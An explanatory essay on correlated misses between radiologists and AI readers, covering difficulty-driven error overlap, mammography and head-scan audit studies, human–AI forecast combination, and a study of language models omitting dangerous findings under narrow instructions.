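Readers who have nothing in common can still share many misses if some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1,000 cases each contain a finding. The finding is easy to see in 900 of them, and each reader misses 2% of those. It is hard to see in the other 100, and each reader misses half of those. Within each group of cases, the readers miss findings independently of each other.

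| | Cases | Missed by each reader | Shared misses | Shared misses expected from the row's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 25.4 | 4.6 |

Overall, shared misses are about 5.5 times as common as expected from the combined miss rates, and phi is 0.33. Yet in this example neither reader has influenced the other, and they need not search in similar ways.

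Software engineers worked out this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some designers had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, assuming that independent teams would make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs picked at random, they showed that

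chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the example above, that is 0.068² + 0.0207, or about 2.5%. The failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. For one plausible spread of difficulty, they calculated that a majority-voting system would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the failures were independent.

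Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system, with instructions not to discuss the work. The researchers ran every program on the same million test inputs. Each program succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number that independence would predict. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The programmers also named similar parts of the task as the hardest.

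The counts for individual programs show how misleading accuracy can be when choosing a second reader. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs. Program 20 failed on all of those inputs too, so it could not have corrected any of the failures. Program 22 was the least reliable program, failing about ten times as often as program 20, but it failed on only 36 of the 323 inputs and was right on the other 287.

When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the failure rate was on average about ten times lower than for single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some readers went too far in taking the experiment as a reason not to use multiple programs at all. Some trios did worse than some single programs, however, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

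Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to two programs drawn from the same population, which is a better description of two radiologists than of a radiologist and a piece of software. A later extension of their model, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, covers programs developed by different methods and finds that using different methods reduces simultaneous failures. Strigini and colleagues apply the same idea to mammography. If the radiologist and the software work separately, then

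shared-miss rate = h × a + covariance of difficulty

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the radiologist also tend to be hard for the software. It is negative if the software does best where the radiologist does worst, and the two then share fewer misses than they would if their misses were independent.

Physicians and AI systems can differ in how much they struggle with complex cases and still miss some of the same ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 written primary-care cases. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 64% of the simplest cases and 37% of the most complex, while one of the AI systems, Doctorina, fell only from 84% to 80%, although the most complex group had only 15 cases. But all five AI systems were wrong on the same eight cases, and on seven of those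 every recorded physician answer was wrong too. A few cases like these can account for most of the shared errors in an audit.

### Telling difficulty from a shared focus

A high overlap is therefore not evidence that being asked the same question led a radiologist and an AI system to neglect the same things. To test that explanation, an auditor first has to account for difficulty, for example by sorting the cases into groups of similar difficulty and comparing the shared misses in each group with the expected number. In the example with easy and hard cases, the excess then disappears. If an excess remains in a real audit, something else may be contributing, though Strigini and colleagues warn that a group that still mixes easy and hard cases will show an excess for that reason alone.

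A finding's size, location and contrast with the surrounding tissue are safer measures of difficulty than how often other radiologists miss it. If those radiologists had the same question as the readers being compared, their misses already include its effect. The 9.1 cm breast mass would count as a hard case by the 66% miss rate of radiologists who were marking nodules, but as an easy one by the 3% miss rate of those who chose from a list. Sorting cases by the 66% rate would make the overlap in misses seem due to difficulty and hide the effect of the question.

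A more direct test keeps the images the same and varies the question. Researchers could give two similar groups of readers the same chest scans, asking one group to mark nodules and the other to report anything abnormal. If the AI system accepts instructions, it could receive both requests. Because the images are equally clear under both, a fall in shared misses under the broader request would suggest that the narrower question had caused some of them. Both groups would need the same reading time, because a broader request may also make people search for longer.

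Readers can also share a weakness without missing the same cases. Four of Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Amoei and colleagues make a similar point about anchoring, the tendency to fix on a first impression. Both clinicians and language models show something like it, but the cases that mislead one need not mislead the other.

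Separate figures for each group also help when the audit contains an unusual mix of cases. Trials of mammography software, for example, include far more cancers than ordinary screening, and may include a higher proportion of difficult ones. In an illustration by Strigini and colleagues, radiologists using such software miss 14% of easy cancers and 61% of difficult ones. If difficult cancers make up 20% of those in the trial but 10% in practice, the overall miss rate is 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in practice, even though the readers haven't changed.

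Their illustration also shows that better software would help most on difficult cancers, even though these are only a tenth of the total. Cutting the software's misses on difficult cancers to a tenth would lower the overall miss rate in practice from 18.9% to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers would lower it only to 18.7%, because the radiologists already find most of those cancers without help.

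### Findings that never enter the table

An audit can count only the misses that its reference standard reveals. If the standard lists only nodules, the audit will not count a missed breast mass on a chest scan, even if it adds thousands more scans.

Knight and Leveson judged the 27 programs against a 28th, which earlier researchers had tested heavily, and acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 28. They considered such a fault very unlikely, and finding one would only have strengthened their conclusion that failures coincide. In a hospital, however, a shared miss that nobody records makes the pair of readers look better than it is.

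The reference standard should cover more than the question the readers were asked. Specialists could create it by examining each scan for any important abnormality, with access to later scans and diagnoses. The hospital could then keep one table for the findings readers were asked to look for and another for other findings.

The ratio to independence in the second table can look reassuring even when a detector contributes nothing. A nodule detector, for example, misses every breast mass. If radiologists miss 66% of them, independence predicts a shared-miss rate of 66% × 100%, or 66%, and the audit will find the same rate. The ratio is therefore 1, the value for a pair with independent errors. Phi is undefined because the detector's results never vary. The problem shows up only in the chance that the detector misses a mass when the radiologist does, which is 100%.

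Shared misses of target findings also take the longest to discover. If either screening reader flags a cancer, further tests can confirm it within weeks, but if both read the mammogram as normal, the cancer is found only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screen. An audit that ends too early will therefore undercount shared misses in particular and overstate how well the readers complement each other.

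### Combining judgements that share evidence

The four-cell table treats each reader's answer as right or wrong. But in many decisions, a person has to combine their own opinion with the AI's into a single estimate, such as the probability of disease. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when combining them helps.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each form an opinion by averaging some of the available clues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If both rely mostly on the same X-ray, λ is close to 1. The paper assumes that people ignore this overlap and treat the AI's opinion as fresh evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect, so they count a suspicious shadow twice if both opinions are based on it.

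The model measures the quality of each source by its precision, which is higher when the source's errors are smaller. Let P be the precision of what the person knew beforehand, H that of the person's own clues and A that of the AI. The average squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

The first term is the error the person would make if the clues were separate, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Suppose P and H are both 1, so the person alone has an error of 0.50, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. A weak AI with a precision of 0.3 raises the error to 0.51, while an AI as precise as the person lowers it to 0.48.

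When λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, the AI needs a minimum precision before it helps, and that minimum rises with the overlap. A precise enough AI does better alone than with the person, because the person keeps giving the shared clues too much weight. That last result depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap. In the same model, someone who allowed for it correctly would never do worse with the AI's opinion than without it.

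Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who combines forecasts sensibly, but does not know exactly how good the AI is, can be sure of benefiting from its forecasts. If the errors are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high, giving the AI's forecast a small weight is certain to help, provided that the forecast has some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, this guarantee holds only when the correlation is small enough relative to the AI's minimum quality and the noise in the person's own forecasts. A person who knows fully how the two forecasts relate to the truth does not need these conditions and can use any new information in the AI's forecast. This is a good reason to measure the relationship on real cases.

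Byun and Wilder then looked at actual forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, both since superseded. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events, but only 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

They also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to predict and correct human errors raised the correlation on future events to nearly 1. Asking it to argue against the obvious view worked better, lowering that correlation to 0.50 and the one for survey experiments to −0.34. By their count, the survey result was the only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task in which the correlation changed from positive to negative. The AI's own forecasts of the survey results became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly smaller error than before,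 though only about 6% below that of the human forecasts alone. Changing the instructions is therefore not a dependable way to make an AI system complement people, at least for forecasts by these models.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a measure that suits these decisions better than counting shared errors. They estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the human decisions alone, and then with the AI's output as well. The difference is the most the AI could add, though real readers may gain much less. The measure can count a missed disease as worse than a false alarm. They demonstrate it on chest X-rays, among other examples.

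### When one flag is enough

A second reader who looks for omissions can be useful even if the two readers' errors are positively correlated. Averaging lets a poor AI forecast pull a good human forecast away from the truth, but in detection, a finding the radiologist has reported can stand even if the AI doesn't flag it. If a flag from either reader is enough to trigger a closer look, the pair misses only what both miss, so its sensitivity before arbitration is 1 minus the shared-miss rate. If the 1,000 cases of Amoei and colleagues were all cancers, the clinician alone would find 90.5% and the pair 98.5%, despite the positive correlation in their errors, compared with 99.3% for the pair if the errors were independent. The gain depends on keeping the readings separate, because automation bias can lead the radiologist to miss a finding that the AI didn't flag.

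Accepting a flag from either reader also means accepting both readers' false alarms, so it helps if those overlap. In the European figures, one reader calls back 50 of the 993 women without cancer. Two such readers would call back 100 if their false alarms never coincided, about 97 if they were independent, and 50 if they were identical. The ideal second reader would miss different cancers but raise the same false alarms, so an audit also needs a four-cell table for people without the disease.

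Arbitration again requires combining opinions. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a physician and an AI system that each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83% if the physician and the AI rely on separate evidence. If the AI only repeats the physician's reading of the same image, the chance stays at 6.5%. To tell which figure is closer, an arbitrator who sees two flags needs to know how often the readers raise the same false alarms.

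## Whether AI misses the cancers that radiologists miss

Radiologists miss many of the same cancers, so the overlap between two radiologists is a natural baseline for judging an AI reader. *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) covered 110 radiologists and 418,041 women screened in Stockholm. The first reader detected 73% of all cancers confirmed within 12 months. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study as showing 85% sensitivity for double reading with consensus. If two readers with 73% sensitivity missed cancers independently, both would miss about 7% (0.27 × 0.27), and together they would find 93%.

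Shared misses explain only part of the gap between 93% and 85%, because consensus can also dismiss a cancer that one reader flagged. Norwegian figures separate these two causes, which the Stockholm figures do not. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women for two years after independent double reading (*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 2022). Screening found 3,024 cancers, and another 911 were interval cancers.

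| What happened at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|
| Both readers passed the mammogram as normal | 735 |
| At least one reader flagged it, but consensus dismissed it | 117 |
| The woman came back, but further tests found no cancer | 59 |

These counts imply that a single reader flagged about 71% of the 3,935 cancers. If two readers' misses were independent, at least one of them would have flagged 91.5%. In fact, at least one reader flagged 81.3%, and the programme diagnosed 76.8%. The readers' tendency to miss the same cancers therefore accounts for about 10 points of the gap between 91.5% and 76.8%, and consensus and further tests account for about 4.5.

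Even that probably attributes too many missed cancers to consensus. The researchers recorded whether a reader flagged the woman's mammogram, but not whether the suspicious spot was the cancer diagnosed later. Consensus dismissed 30,242 women. If these women developed interval cancers at the same rate as women whom both readers had passed, about 51 of them would have had one, so nearly half of the 117 may be cancers that neither reader noticed.

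Whether the cancers were visible matters more, because the 735 include some that nobody could have seen at the time. If all of them are counted, shared misses are about 2.2 times as common as they would be if the readers missed cancers independently. If only a fifth were visible, as in the English reviews of interval cancers, the readers shared about 150 real misses, or 1.6 times the expected number.

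Danish readers also tended to miss the same cancers. *Screening mammography* gives results for 578 cancers in the Copenhagen region. The first reader found 66% of them, the second 62%, and the consensus reading 72%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, they would have found 87% between them.

In the Norwegian data, a radiologist flagged about 85% of the cancers that a colleague flagged, but only about 36% of those that the colleague missed. These rates let us compare an AI reader with a second radiologist.

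### The earlier mammogram or the later one

Jiang and colleagues asked whether AI could find cancers that had escaped double reading. They studied 729 cancers found at screening in Australia, all in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had read as normal. Experienced radiologists compared the two examinations and labelled about a quarter of the cancers "missed", because they judged that these had been visible on the earlier mammogram and should have led to action. The rest had shown either no signs or signs too slight to act on.

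The researchers tested two publicly available models, GMIC and GLAM, after training them further on mammograms from the same collection. GMIC found 83% of the missed cancers and 90% of the others, while GLAM found 80% and 87%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding GMIC to double reading could find over 82% of the cancers that would otherwise be missed.

The models almost certainly read the later mammograms, whereas that conclusion depends on their having read the earlier ones. GMIC found 344 of the 386 cancers (89%) that experts could not see on the earlier mammogram even when they knew the diagnosis. Software is unlikely to find that many from the earlier images. The screening radiologists had found all of these cancers on the later mammograms.

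The study therefore shows, more narrowly, that cancers two radiologists had missed in one screening round were still somewhat harder for software to find in a later one. Size does not seem to be the reason, since GMIC found 88% of tumours up to 2 cm across but 83% of the previously missed cancers. Both models also did worse where experts disagreed about location. GMIC found 86% of missed cancers and GLAM 84% when two radiologists drew almost identical boxes around them, compared with 79% and 74% when the boxes differed most.

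An older study, *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (2022), did run software on the earlier images. Reviewers judged that 67 of 207 cancers had shown signs on those images, and the software correctly marked the location of 27 missed cancers.

### Rereading mammograms that came before interval cancers

Interval cancers provide a more direct test, because the software reads the same image that the radiologists cleared. But many of these cancers were not visible at the time, and a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast can raise the software's score for the examination, both of which can distort the result.

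*Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) examined 148 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a normal result, identified from 184,935 screening mammograms at an American hospital. At least three radiologists sorted the cancers by what the earlier mammogram showed. AI software scored 131 of the earlier mammograms from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a flag.

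| What the earlier mammogram showed | Share of the 148 cancers | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| A cancer missed through a reading error | 17% | 90% |
| Slight signs that justified action | 26% | 89% |
| Slight signs that did not justify action | 22% | 72% |

Despite these rates, the software marked the correct location in only 35% to 68% of cancers, depending on the category of visible cancer. A mark in the wrong place might still bring a woman back for tests that happen to reveal the cancer, but a radiologist would more likely look at the marked spot, see nothing wrong and dismiss it.

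In *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Bahl, Langarica and colleagues (2025) counted a cancer as found only if the AI marked the right place. Manisha Bahl explains in RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* that giving credit for any flagged examination may inflate sensitivity. The software located 73 of 224 interval cancers (33%) on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that reduces tissue overlap, compared with 282 of 334 cancers (84%) that radiologists had found at screening. The interval cancers it located were larger at surgery than those it missed (37 mm against 22 mm) and had more often spread to the lymph nodes.

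The drop from 84% to 33% arises partly because AI and radiologists miss some of the same visible cancers, and partly because some cancers were invisible to any reader. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which studied a Norwegian programme with independent double reading. The software they tested located 16 of 46 interval cancers (35%), almost the same share as in the American study. Three radiologists, who knew where each cancer had appeared, reviewed the earlier images. They classed 8 cancers as obvious and 10 as showing subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified a recall. The software located 5 of the 8 obvious cancers and 5 of the 10 subtle ones.

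The AI found 56% of the cancers that were visible in hindsight and 21% of the rest. The first figure better measures how well the AI complements a radiologist, because a radiologist is unlikely to act on a mark where there is nothing to see. But it is based on only 18 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 78%.

Results also depend on how readily the software flags a scan and which patients it examines. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a 2024 British study in which a program set to raise few false alarms flagged nearly one in four interval cancers that two readers had missed, and marked the right place in almost three-quarters of those it flagged. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that another program located only 3 of 18 cancers in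 women with earlier breast surgery or metal markers from a biopsy. Half of those 18 cancers were found on MRI scans of women at high risk, so many may not have been visible on a mammogram.

### Starting from the software's misses

Studies of interval cancers start with cancers that radiologists missed, so on their own they cannot show which cancers AI would miss among those radiologists find. Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* reports that Ok Hee Woo and colleagues in South Korea ran commercial software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The software failed to locate 154 of the cancers (14%). Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the software had missed judged 95 of those 154 (61.7%) suspicious enough to act on.

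The other 59 come closest to shared misses. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, says in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers that AI missed. A radiologist working with this program could therefore catch perhaps 60% of the cancers it misses.

That is probably the optimistic end. Every woman in the series had cancer, which may have made the three radiologists more willing to act on a faint sign than they would be in screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has it. The series also leaves out cancers that had not yet been diagnosed, which are the ones most likely to have escaped both readers. Hall (2025), in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, mentions that more than 40% of the cancers were in the most suspicious category, which would make the software's 14%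 miss rate look too low, and that more than 70% of the women had dense breasts, which would have the opposite effect.

### When all four cells are known

A few studies report enough to work out how many cancers both radiologists and AI found, how many only radiologists found, how many only AI found, and how many both missed. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI software with radiologists' original reports for 454 women who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other.

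| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 205 | 66 |
| Software missed it | 38 | 145 |

If the software and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, they would have shared about 85 misses. They shared 145, which is 1.7 times as many. The software found 84% of the cancers that radiologists found and 31% of those they missed. Its scores also suggest that similar cancers were hard to detect for both. On a scale from 0 to 100, its median score was 81 for cancers that both found and 33 for those that only the software found.

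Unlike most series, this one includes cancers that doctors found by ultrasound, MRI or examination after a normal mammogram. Leaving these cancers out removes most of the misses that radiologists and the software share. If Jung and colleagues had kept only the 309 cancers that at least one reader found on the mammogram, it would have seemed that the radiologists and the software never missed the same cancer.

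But some of the 145 were surely invisible on the mammogram, and the estimate of overlap depends heavily on how many. If only 12 were visible, the software would have found 66 of the 78 visible cancers that radiologists missed, or 85%. That is about its rate for the cancers they found, so the software and the radiologists would share no more misses than independence predicts. They would share more if more than 12 were visible, which seems likely given the other evidence, but the study did not count the visible cancers.

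Studies of ordinary screening avoid the problem of an unusual sample but include few cancers. Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* describes an analysis of the South Korean AI-STREAM trial, with 24,543 women and 148 cancers. The software missed 15 cancers, of which radiologists detected 12, and it found 5 that radiologists had missed. Both therefore missed the same 3 cancers, when fewer than 1 shared miss would be expected if their misses were independent. Follow-up lasted only a year, so the researchers may not yet have known about other cancers that both had missed.

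The same comparison is possible outside breast screening. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three programs for detecting bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 consecutive emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The first reader, usually a doctor in training, missed 24 of 176 bleeds. A qualified radiologist read every scan within a few days and caught 16 of the 24.

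The best program, made by Aidoc, caught 17 of the bleeds that the first reader missed. The other two caught 3 each, although another table in the paper implies 6 for one of them. Either count is a smaller share than the 61% and 64% of all bleeds that these two programs found, most of which the first reader had already reported.

These figures also leave out some shared misses, because the researchers checked the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or program had flagged, but not the 3,517 that both radiologists and all three programs had passed. Järlevi and colleagues think so many readers would have missed few important bleeds, but they cannot confirm this with the study's design.

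Put side by side, the studies show the same pattern.

| Second reader | Share found of what the first reader found | Share found of what the first reader missed |
|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist, Norwegian screening | about 85% | about 36% |
| Software, Jung and colleagues | 84% | 31% |
| Software, Bahl and colleagues | 84% | 33% |
| Software, AI-STREAM trial | 91% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| Best program, Järlevi and colleagues | 93% | 71% (17 of 24) |
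| A weaker program, Järlevi and colleagues | 72% | 13% (3 of 24) |

In every row, the second reader does worse on the cancers the first reader missed, so AI's misses are not independent of human readers' misses. This pattern could arise solely because some cancers are harder to detect than others.

In the two largest breast studies, the software's misses overlapped with radiologists' misses about as much as radiologists' misses overlap with one another. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian figures count a flag anywhere on the mammogram, while the software had to mark the right place, and because follow-up differed. Still, it doesn't support the idea that AI repeats human misses far more than a colleague would, or the hope that it misses entirely different cancers. The choice of program matters more. On the same 24 missed bleeds, one program was as useful as a qualified radiologist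 and another was nearly useless.

### Which lesions are hard for both

Researchers have described disagreements between people and AI in more detail than the cases that both missed. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 14 radiologists described 26 cancers on which software and at least one earlier human reader had disagreed. The 15 that the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that people missed. This suggests that software can catch some fairly large cancers that a person overlooks. But the sample excludes every cancer that the software and all the human readers missed, so it cannot show what makes a cancer hard for both to detect.

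The best available clue is which features appear in separate accounts of both human and AI misses. One is architectural distortion, where the cancer pulls the surrounding tissue out of its normal pattern without forming a clear lump. László Tabár, a Swedish radiologist commenting on the Stockholm study in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*, names it among the cancers that people frequently miss, and the AI-STREAM researchers list it among the features of cancers that radiologists missed. It was also the reason for 12 of the 95 actionable AI misses in Woo's study.

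Dense breast tissue can also hide cancers, because both look white on a mammogram. It accounted for 56 of Woo's 95 actionable misses. In the Danish figures, the first reader's sensitivity fell from 73% in the least dense breasts to 62% in the third of four density categories. However, radiologists judged all 95 of Woo's cases to be actionable, so a person could have caught the cancers that the software missed. These cases show that density makes cancers harder for software to detect too, but not that software and radiologists miss the same ones.

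Jiang and colleagues suggest that radiologists, who form a quick impression of the whole image before they search it, may also miss cancers because that impression gives them no sense that anything is wrong. In earlier work, a computer analysis of overall texture could barely distinguish mammograms in which two radiologists had missed a cancer from those of healthy women, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Jiang and colleagues hope that software that inspects small areas closely can compensate. Their own results only partly support this, since both models found fewer of the cancers that radiologists had missed than of the others.

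Some differences are more useful for deciding how to divide the work between radiologists and software. Woo's software missed 22 actionable cancers because they lay outside the area where breast tissue normally appears, which a radiologist can learn to check. In Jung's study, 68% of the women whose cancers only the radiologist found had kept the treated breast after surgery for their first tumour, compared with 41% of the women whose cancers only the software found. Invasive lobular cancer, which often grows without forming a distinct lump, made up 12% of the cancers found only by the software (8 cancers) and 3% of those found only by radiologists (1 cancer), a difference that could be due to chance.

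On the head scans, the bleeds that people missed were mostly very small and shallow, over the upper surface of the brain. The best program caught most of the first reader's misses, but the two weaker programs found few of them.

### False alarms overlap less

*What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison of 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations in which radiologists and software each raised a false alarm in 10%. Both raised one in only 71 examinations, or 13% of the examinations with any false alarm.

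Chance alone would have produced about 32, so the false alarms overlap somewhat. But calling back every woman either reader flagged would raise the share with a false alarm from 10% to about 18%. False alarms also partly overlapped in Bahl's study, where the software flagged 27% of the women radiologists had called back unnecessarily, compared with 14% of those they had correctly cleared.

People and software also raise false alarms about different things. In the comparison that Hall describes, 40% of the software's false findings were harmless calcium deposits, while 47% of the radiologists' were apparent masses. Of the women with a false alarm from software alone, 24% had dense breasts, compared with 57% of those with a false alarm from radiologists alone. On the head scans, 85 of one program's 110 false marks were on a normal fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, which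 it mistook for blood. An arbitrator who knows about this kind of error can dismiss these marks quickly.

When people and software raise the same false alarm, it may deserve more attention. In 46 of the 71 examinations that both had flagged, they had marked at least one of the same findings. Doctors took a biopsy in 39% of these cases, and 44% of the biopsies showed a high-risk lesion, which is not cancer but makes a later cancer more likely.

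## What an AI reader omits when its question is narrow

In these comparisons, the software and the radiologists were looking for the same findings. An AI reader can also leave out findings outside its question, as most radiologists did with the breast mass. This can happen because a detector has no output for other kinds of abnormality, because a model's written instructions limit it to one question, or because a model trained on past radiology reports has learned to leave out whatever radiologists tended not to mention.

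| Cause of the omission | What researchers have measured | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| No output for the finding | How common such findings are in ordinary patients | How many of them the radiologist would miss too |
| An instruction to address one question | A large drop in reporting in constructed cases | The size of the drop on real scans |
| Training on incomplete reports | Omissions in the reports, and the harm when researchers add more on purpose | That the clinical question caused the omissions, and that products in use repeat them |

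### Findings the software cannot report

López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial program on X-rays of 784 emergency patients in Madrid. The program could report only lung nodules, lung opacities (pale areas that often mean pneumonia), fluid around the lungs, fractures, and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Opacities were the most common of the five, at 14% of patients. A senior radiologist also found abnormalities in the central part of the chest, mostly enlarged hearts, in 16% of patients and other lung findings in 20%, none of which the program could report.

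The trainee radiologist used as the human comparison assessed the same five findings as the program. The study therefore shows how much falls outside those five findings, but not how often a radiologist would also omit it.

Developers sometimes limit the findings an AI reader can flag on purpose. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a program that compares finished reports with the X-rays. Its image detector was trained to recognise many findings, but the developers let only seven kinds trigger a second look, including nodules, pneumothorax and rib fractures. Excluding hardening of the aorta and wear in the spine spares radiologists many alerts that would rarely change treatment, but the developers also excluded an enlarged heart.

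Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much an AI reader omits. In *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a chest X-ray program used in primary care had a sensitivity of only 48%, but its accuracy was 95% because correct negative results far outnumbered the findings it missed.

### A detector with a different question

A detector's narrow task becomes an advantage when the radiologist is looking for something else. In *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and produce hormones. They ran it on low-dose chest CT scans, a common test for lung cancer that usually reaches far enough down to show these glands. Two radiologists who specialise in the urinary system examined every gland to set the reference standard, and the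 researchers then compared the model with the original radiology reports. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Glands examined | 7,325 | 1,545 |
| Abnormal glands | 78 | 138 |
| Found by the model | 64 (82%) | 133 (96%) |
| Reported as abnormal by radiologists | 32 (41%) | 14 (10%) |
| False alarms from the model | 46 | 14 |
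| False alarms in the reports | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues do not say how many abnormal glands both the reports and the model missed, but their totals limit that number. At the second hospital, the reports left out 124 abnormal glands and the model missed only 5 in all, so it must have found at least 119 of the 124, or 96%. At the first hospital, it found at least 32 of 46, or 70%. In the two largest breast studies, software found only about a third of the cancers that radiologists had missed. The comparison somewhat favors the adrenal model, because all the adrenal abnormalities were visible on the scan and many of the breast cancers were not.

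The radiologists may have left some abnormalities out of their reports because they considered them unimportant. Most adrenal masses are harmless, although up to 7% are cancerous or produce excess hormones. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the second hospital, 77 of the 138 abnormal glands contained a mass or nodule, which doctors should assess according to guidelines. The reports mentioned only 14 abnormal glands, so they left out at least 63 of those 77.

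The result also does not show that AI reads adrenal glands better than radiologists do, since radiologists supplied the correct answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to routine priorities, as the reporting radiologists were concentrating on the lungs and most were chest or general specialists. Another radiologist asked only about the adrenals might have done as well as the model, but would have taken much longer. The adrenal model's task is also as narrow as any nodule detector's.

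### An instruction to work up the nodule

Large language models and vision-language models (which take images as well as text) can describe almost any finding, but their reports depend partly on their instructions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether asking these models about one finding makes them leave out a more dangerous one.

Shin gave each model the same case under an open instruction and a narrow one. For each case, the gap is

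gap = (danger reported under the open instruction) − (danger reported under the narrow instruction)

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Shin averages the gap only over cases in which the model reported the danger under the open instruction. Without this restriction, a model that could not recognise the danger at all would seem to have left it out because of the narrow instruction.

The main experiment used written descriptions of scans. Shin paired each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings to make 64 cases. These findings included free air under the diaphragm, a sign of a perforated bowel, and tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and can kill within minutes. Four models received each case with three different instructions.

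| Share of cases in which the model reported the danger | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule, nothing else | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The models usually did the requested work well. When Shin repeated the work-up test, the two GPT models completed the work-up in about nine cases out of ten but left out the danger in about eight. A hospital that scored only what they wrote about the nodule would have found their work satisfactory.

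A second experiment adapted the gorilla study to AI. Shin took 12 public images of the chest and added a yellow star or a faint disc over one lung, making 48 pictures. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see, "including anything unexpected or artificial". GPT-4o mentioned the star in none of the counting trials and 96% of the open ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 54% and 88%. The open instruction came close to asking for the star, so the 96% and 88% figures probably overstate how often the models would mention it after a general request. Under the same instruction, GPT-4o also described an artificial object in 4 of 11 images that had none.

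### Why some models left out less

To find out what triggers the omissions, Shin took 24 of the written cases and added zero to three questions about the nodule to a neutral request for a report. The models reported the danger every time when no question was added, but almost never when one was. More questions did not lower the rate further, and with three, Claude Haiku reported the danger 88% of the time.

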